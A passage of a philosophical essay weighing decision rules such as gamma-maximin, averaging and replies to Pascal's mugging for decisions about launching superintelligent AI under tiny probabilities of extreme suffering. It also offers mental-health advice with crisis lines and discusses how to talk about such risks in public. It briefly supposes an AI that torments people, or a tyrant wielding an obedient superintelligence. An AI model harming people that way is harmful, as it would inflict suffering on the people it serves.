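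Under a third rule, gamma-maximin, she should choose the option that does best when each is judged on its least favourable probabilities. Launching could be worth as little as −4,178 years, so she should not launch. The answer depends on the highest probability in the range, which usually has the least evidence behind it. Not launching also has a worst case. If a pause could carry up to a 1 in 20 chance that a tyrant secretly builds superintelligence and torments people for just as long, not launching could be worth as little as −6,962 years, and this cautious rule would favour launching.

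Averaging seems the best of these methods for an overall estimate, as long as anyone who uses it also shows how much of the result comes from the top of the range. Caution about the worst case makes more sense for measures that take little time or money and couldn't lead to a comparably bad outcome themselves, such as checking that an update can't reverse an AI's goal.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story, with a friend advising Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates. That is good advice when a conclusion depends almost entirely on one speculative number, because if the number is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the conclusion is probably wrong too.

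### Whether equally unlikely bliss cancels the suffering

Perhaps we can leave out the most extreme suffering because equally extreme happiness is just as likely. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) gives this kind of answer to a mugger who promises Pascal endless bliss in exchange for his wallet. Pascal has no more reason to expect endless bliss if he hands over the wallet than if he keeps it, since another stranger might reward him for refusing. The mugger mentions only one remote possibility and omits those that favor keeping the wallet.

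Hiller and Hasan allow this only when the possibilities are symmetrical. They would not use it to excuse pollution, for example, because a car trip that emits greenhouse gases is more likely to make the world slightly worse than slightly better.

Their answer works well against bizarre stories about AI. If someone claims that an AI will torment people unless we do exactly as they say, we can just as easily imagine one that torments people who obey. The answer works less well against the main routes to bad survival, such as a cruel ruler with an obedient superintelligence. That outcome requires someone to build a superintelligence, and declining to build one does not create an equal chance of the same suffering.

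A launch could also lead to extraordinary happiness, but whether that offsets the possible suffering depends on how likely and how extreme each is. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of lives a hundred times as good as ordinary good ones, and the same chance of bad survival at *s* = 100. Compared with an ordinary successful launch, the first adds 139 expected years and the second subtracts 141, so they almost cancel. If the chance of suffering stays the same but the happiness is ten times as likely, the happiness adds about 1,390 years. If it is a tenth as likely, it adds only 14.

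Extreme happiness may be more likely than extreme suffering, since developers are trying to help people, but it may not be able to match the intensity of the worst pain. A fanatic must consider both possibilities, so her answer depends on the ratio between two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. A small change in assumptions can therefore turn a fanatical argument against launching into one for it.

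### What follows for one person

None of these estimates gives anyone a reason to end or shorten their life. They compare policies under assumptions chosen partly to explore their consequences, and they do not predict what will happen to any particular person. The values of *h* are guesses and illustrations that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

An earlier calculation gave a child saved from malaria a negative expected future. Such a result is a sign that the model has left something out or gone wrong, not a judgment about the worth of anyone's life.

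The value of a person's present life is far less speculative. She has people she loves, things she enjoys and plans she cares about, and other people's lives would be worse without her. She may also live to see a very good future in which medicine cures diseases that now seem incurable. Many people who take the risks of AI seriously think a good future is much more likely than lasting torment. People also have time to learn more and reduce the dangers.

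The philosophical arguments also give a person no reason to let a remote possibility determine how they live. A common defence of maximizing expected value is that it works out well over a long series of gambles. Bradley Monton objects that each of us lives only once and for a fairly short time. Wilkinson rejects this as an objection to fanaticism in morality but accepts that it has some force when people decide about their own lives.

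Fear makes it harder to think clearly about this. The body can react to a frightening scenario as if the danger were present, and a frightened person tends to keep returning to the worst possibility and lose sight of likelier ones. Taking a long break from the subject is sensible and does not make anyone less safe. Anyone who is thinking about suicide should tell someone they trust and contact a doctor or a crisis line straight away. In the United States and Canada, people can call or text 988, and in the UK and Ireland they can call Samaritans on 116 123. Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services.

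### Discussing it in public

Some people who have read about AI and extreme suffering say they could think of little else for weeks. Vivid accounts of torture may do the most harm to already anxious readers, who can usually do little about the risk. Such accounts also make an unlikely outcome feel likely, and that feeling is a poor basis for public decisions.

The main argument for discussing it anyway is that many people care much more about themselves and those they know than about beings in the distant future. Longtermist arguments about s-risks leave them unmoved, but they might support work against the same dangers if they knew that people alive today could be among the victims. The danger from rulers is particularly easy to explain because history has many examples.

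One reply is that milder and more probable harms may be enough to interest people, without their having to imagine the most extreme suffering. That seems right, and it suggests that writers can reduce the distress without avoiding the subject. For example, a warning about a dictator with an obedient AI can cover how he might gain power, how likely that is and what would stop him, without describing what he would do to his prisoners.
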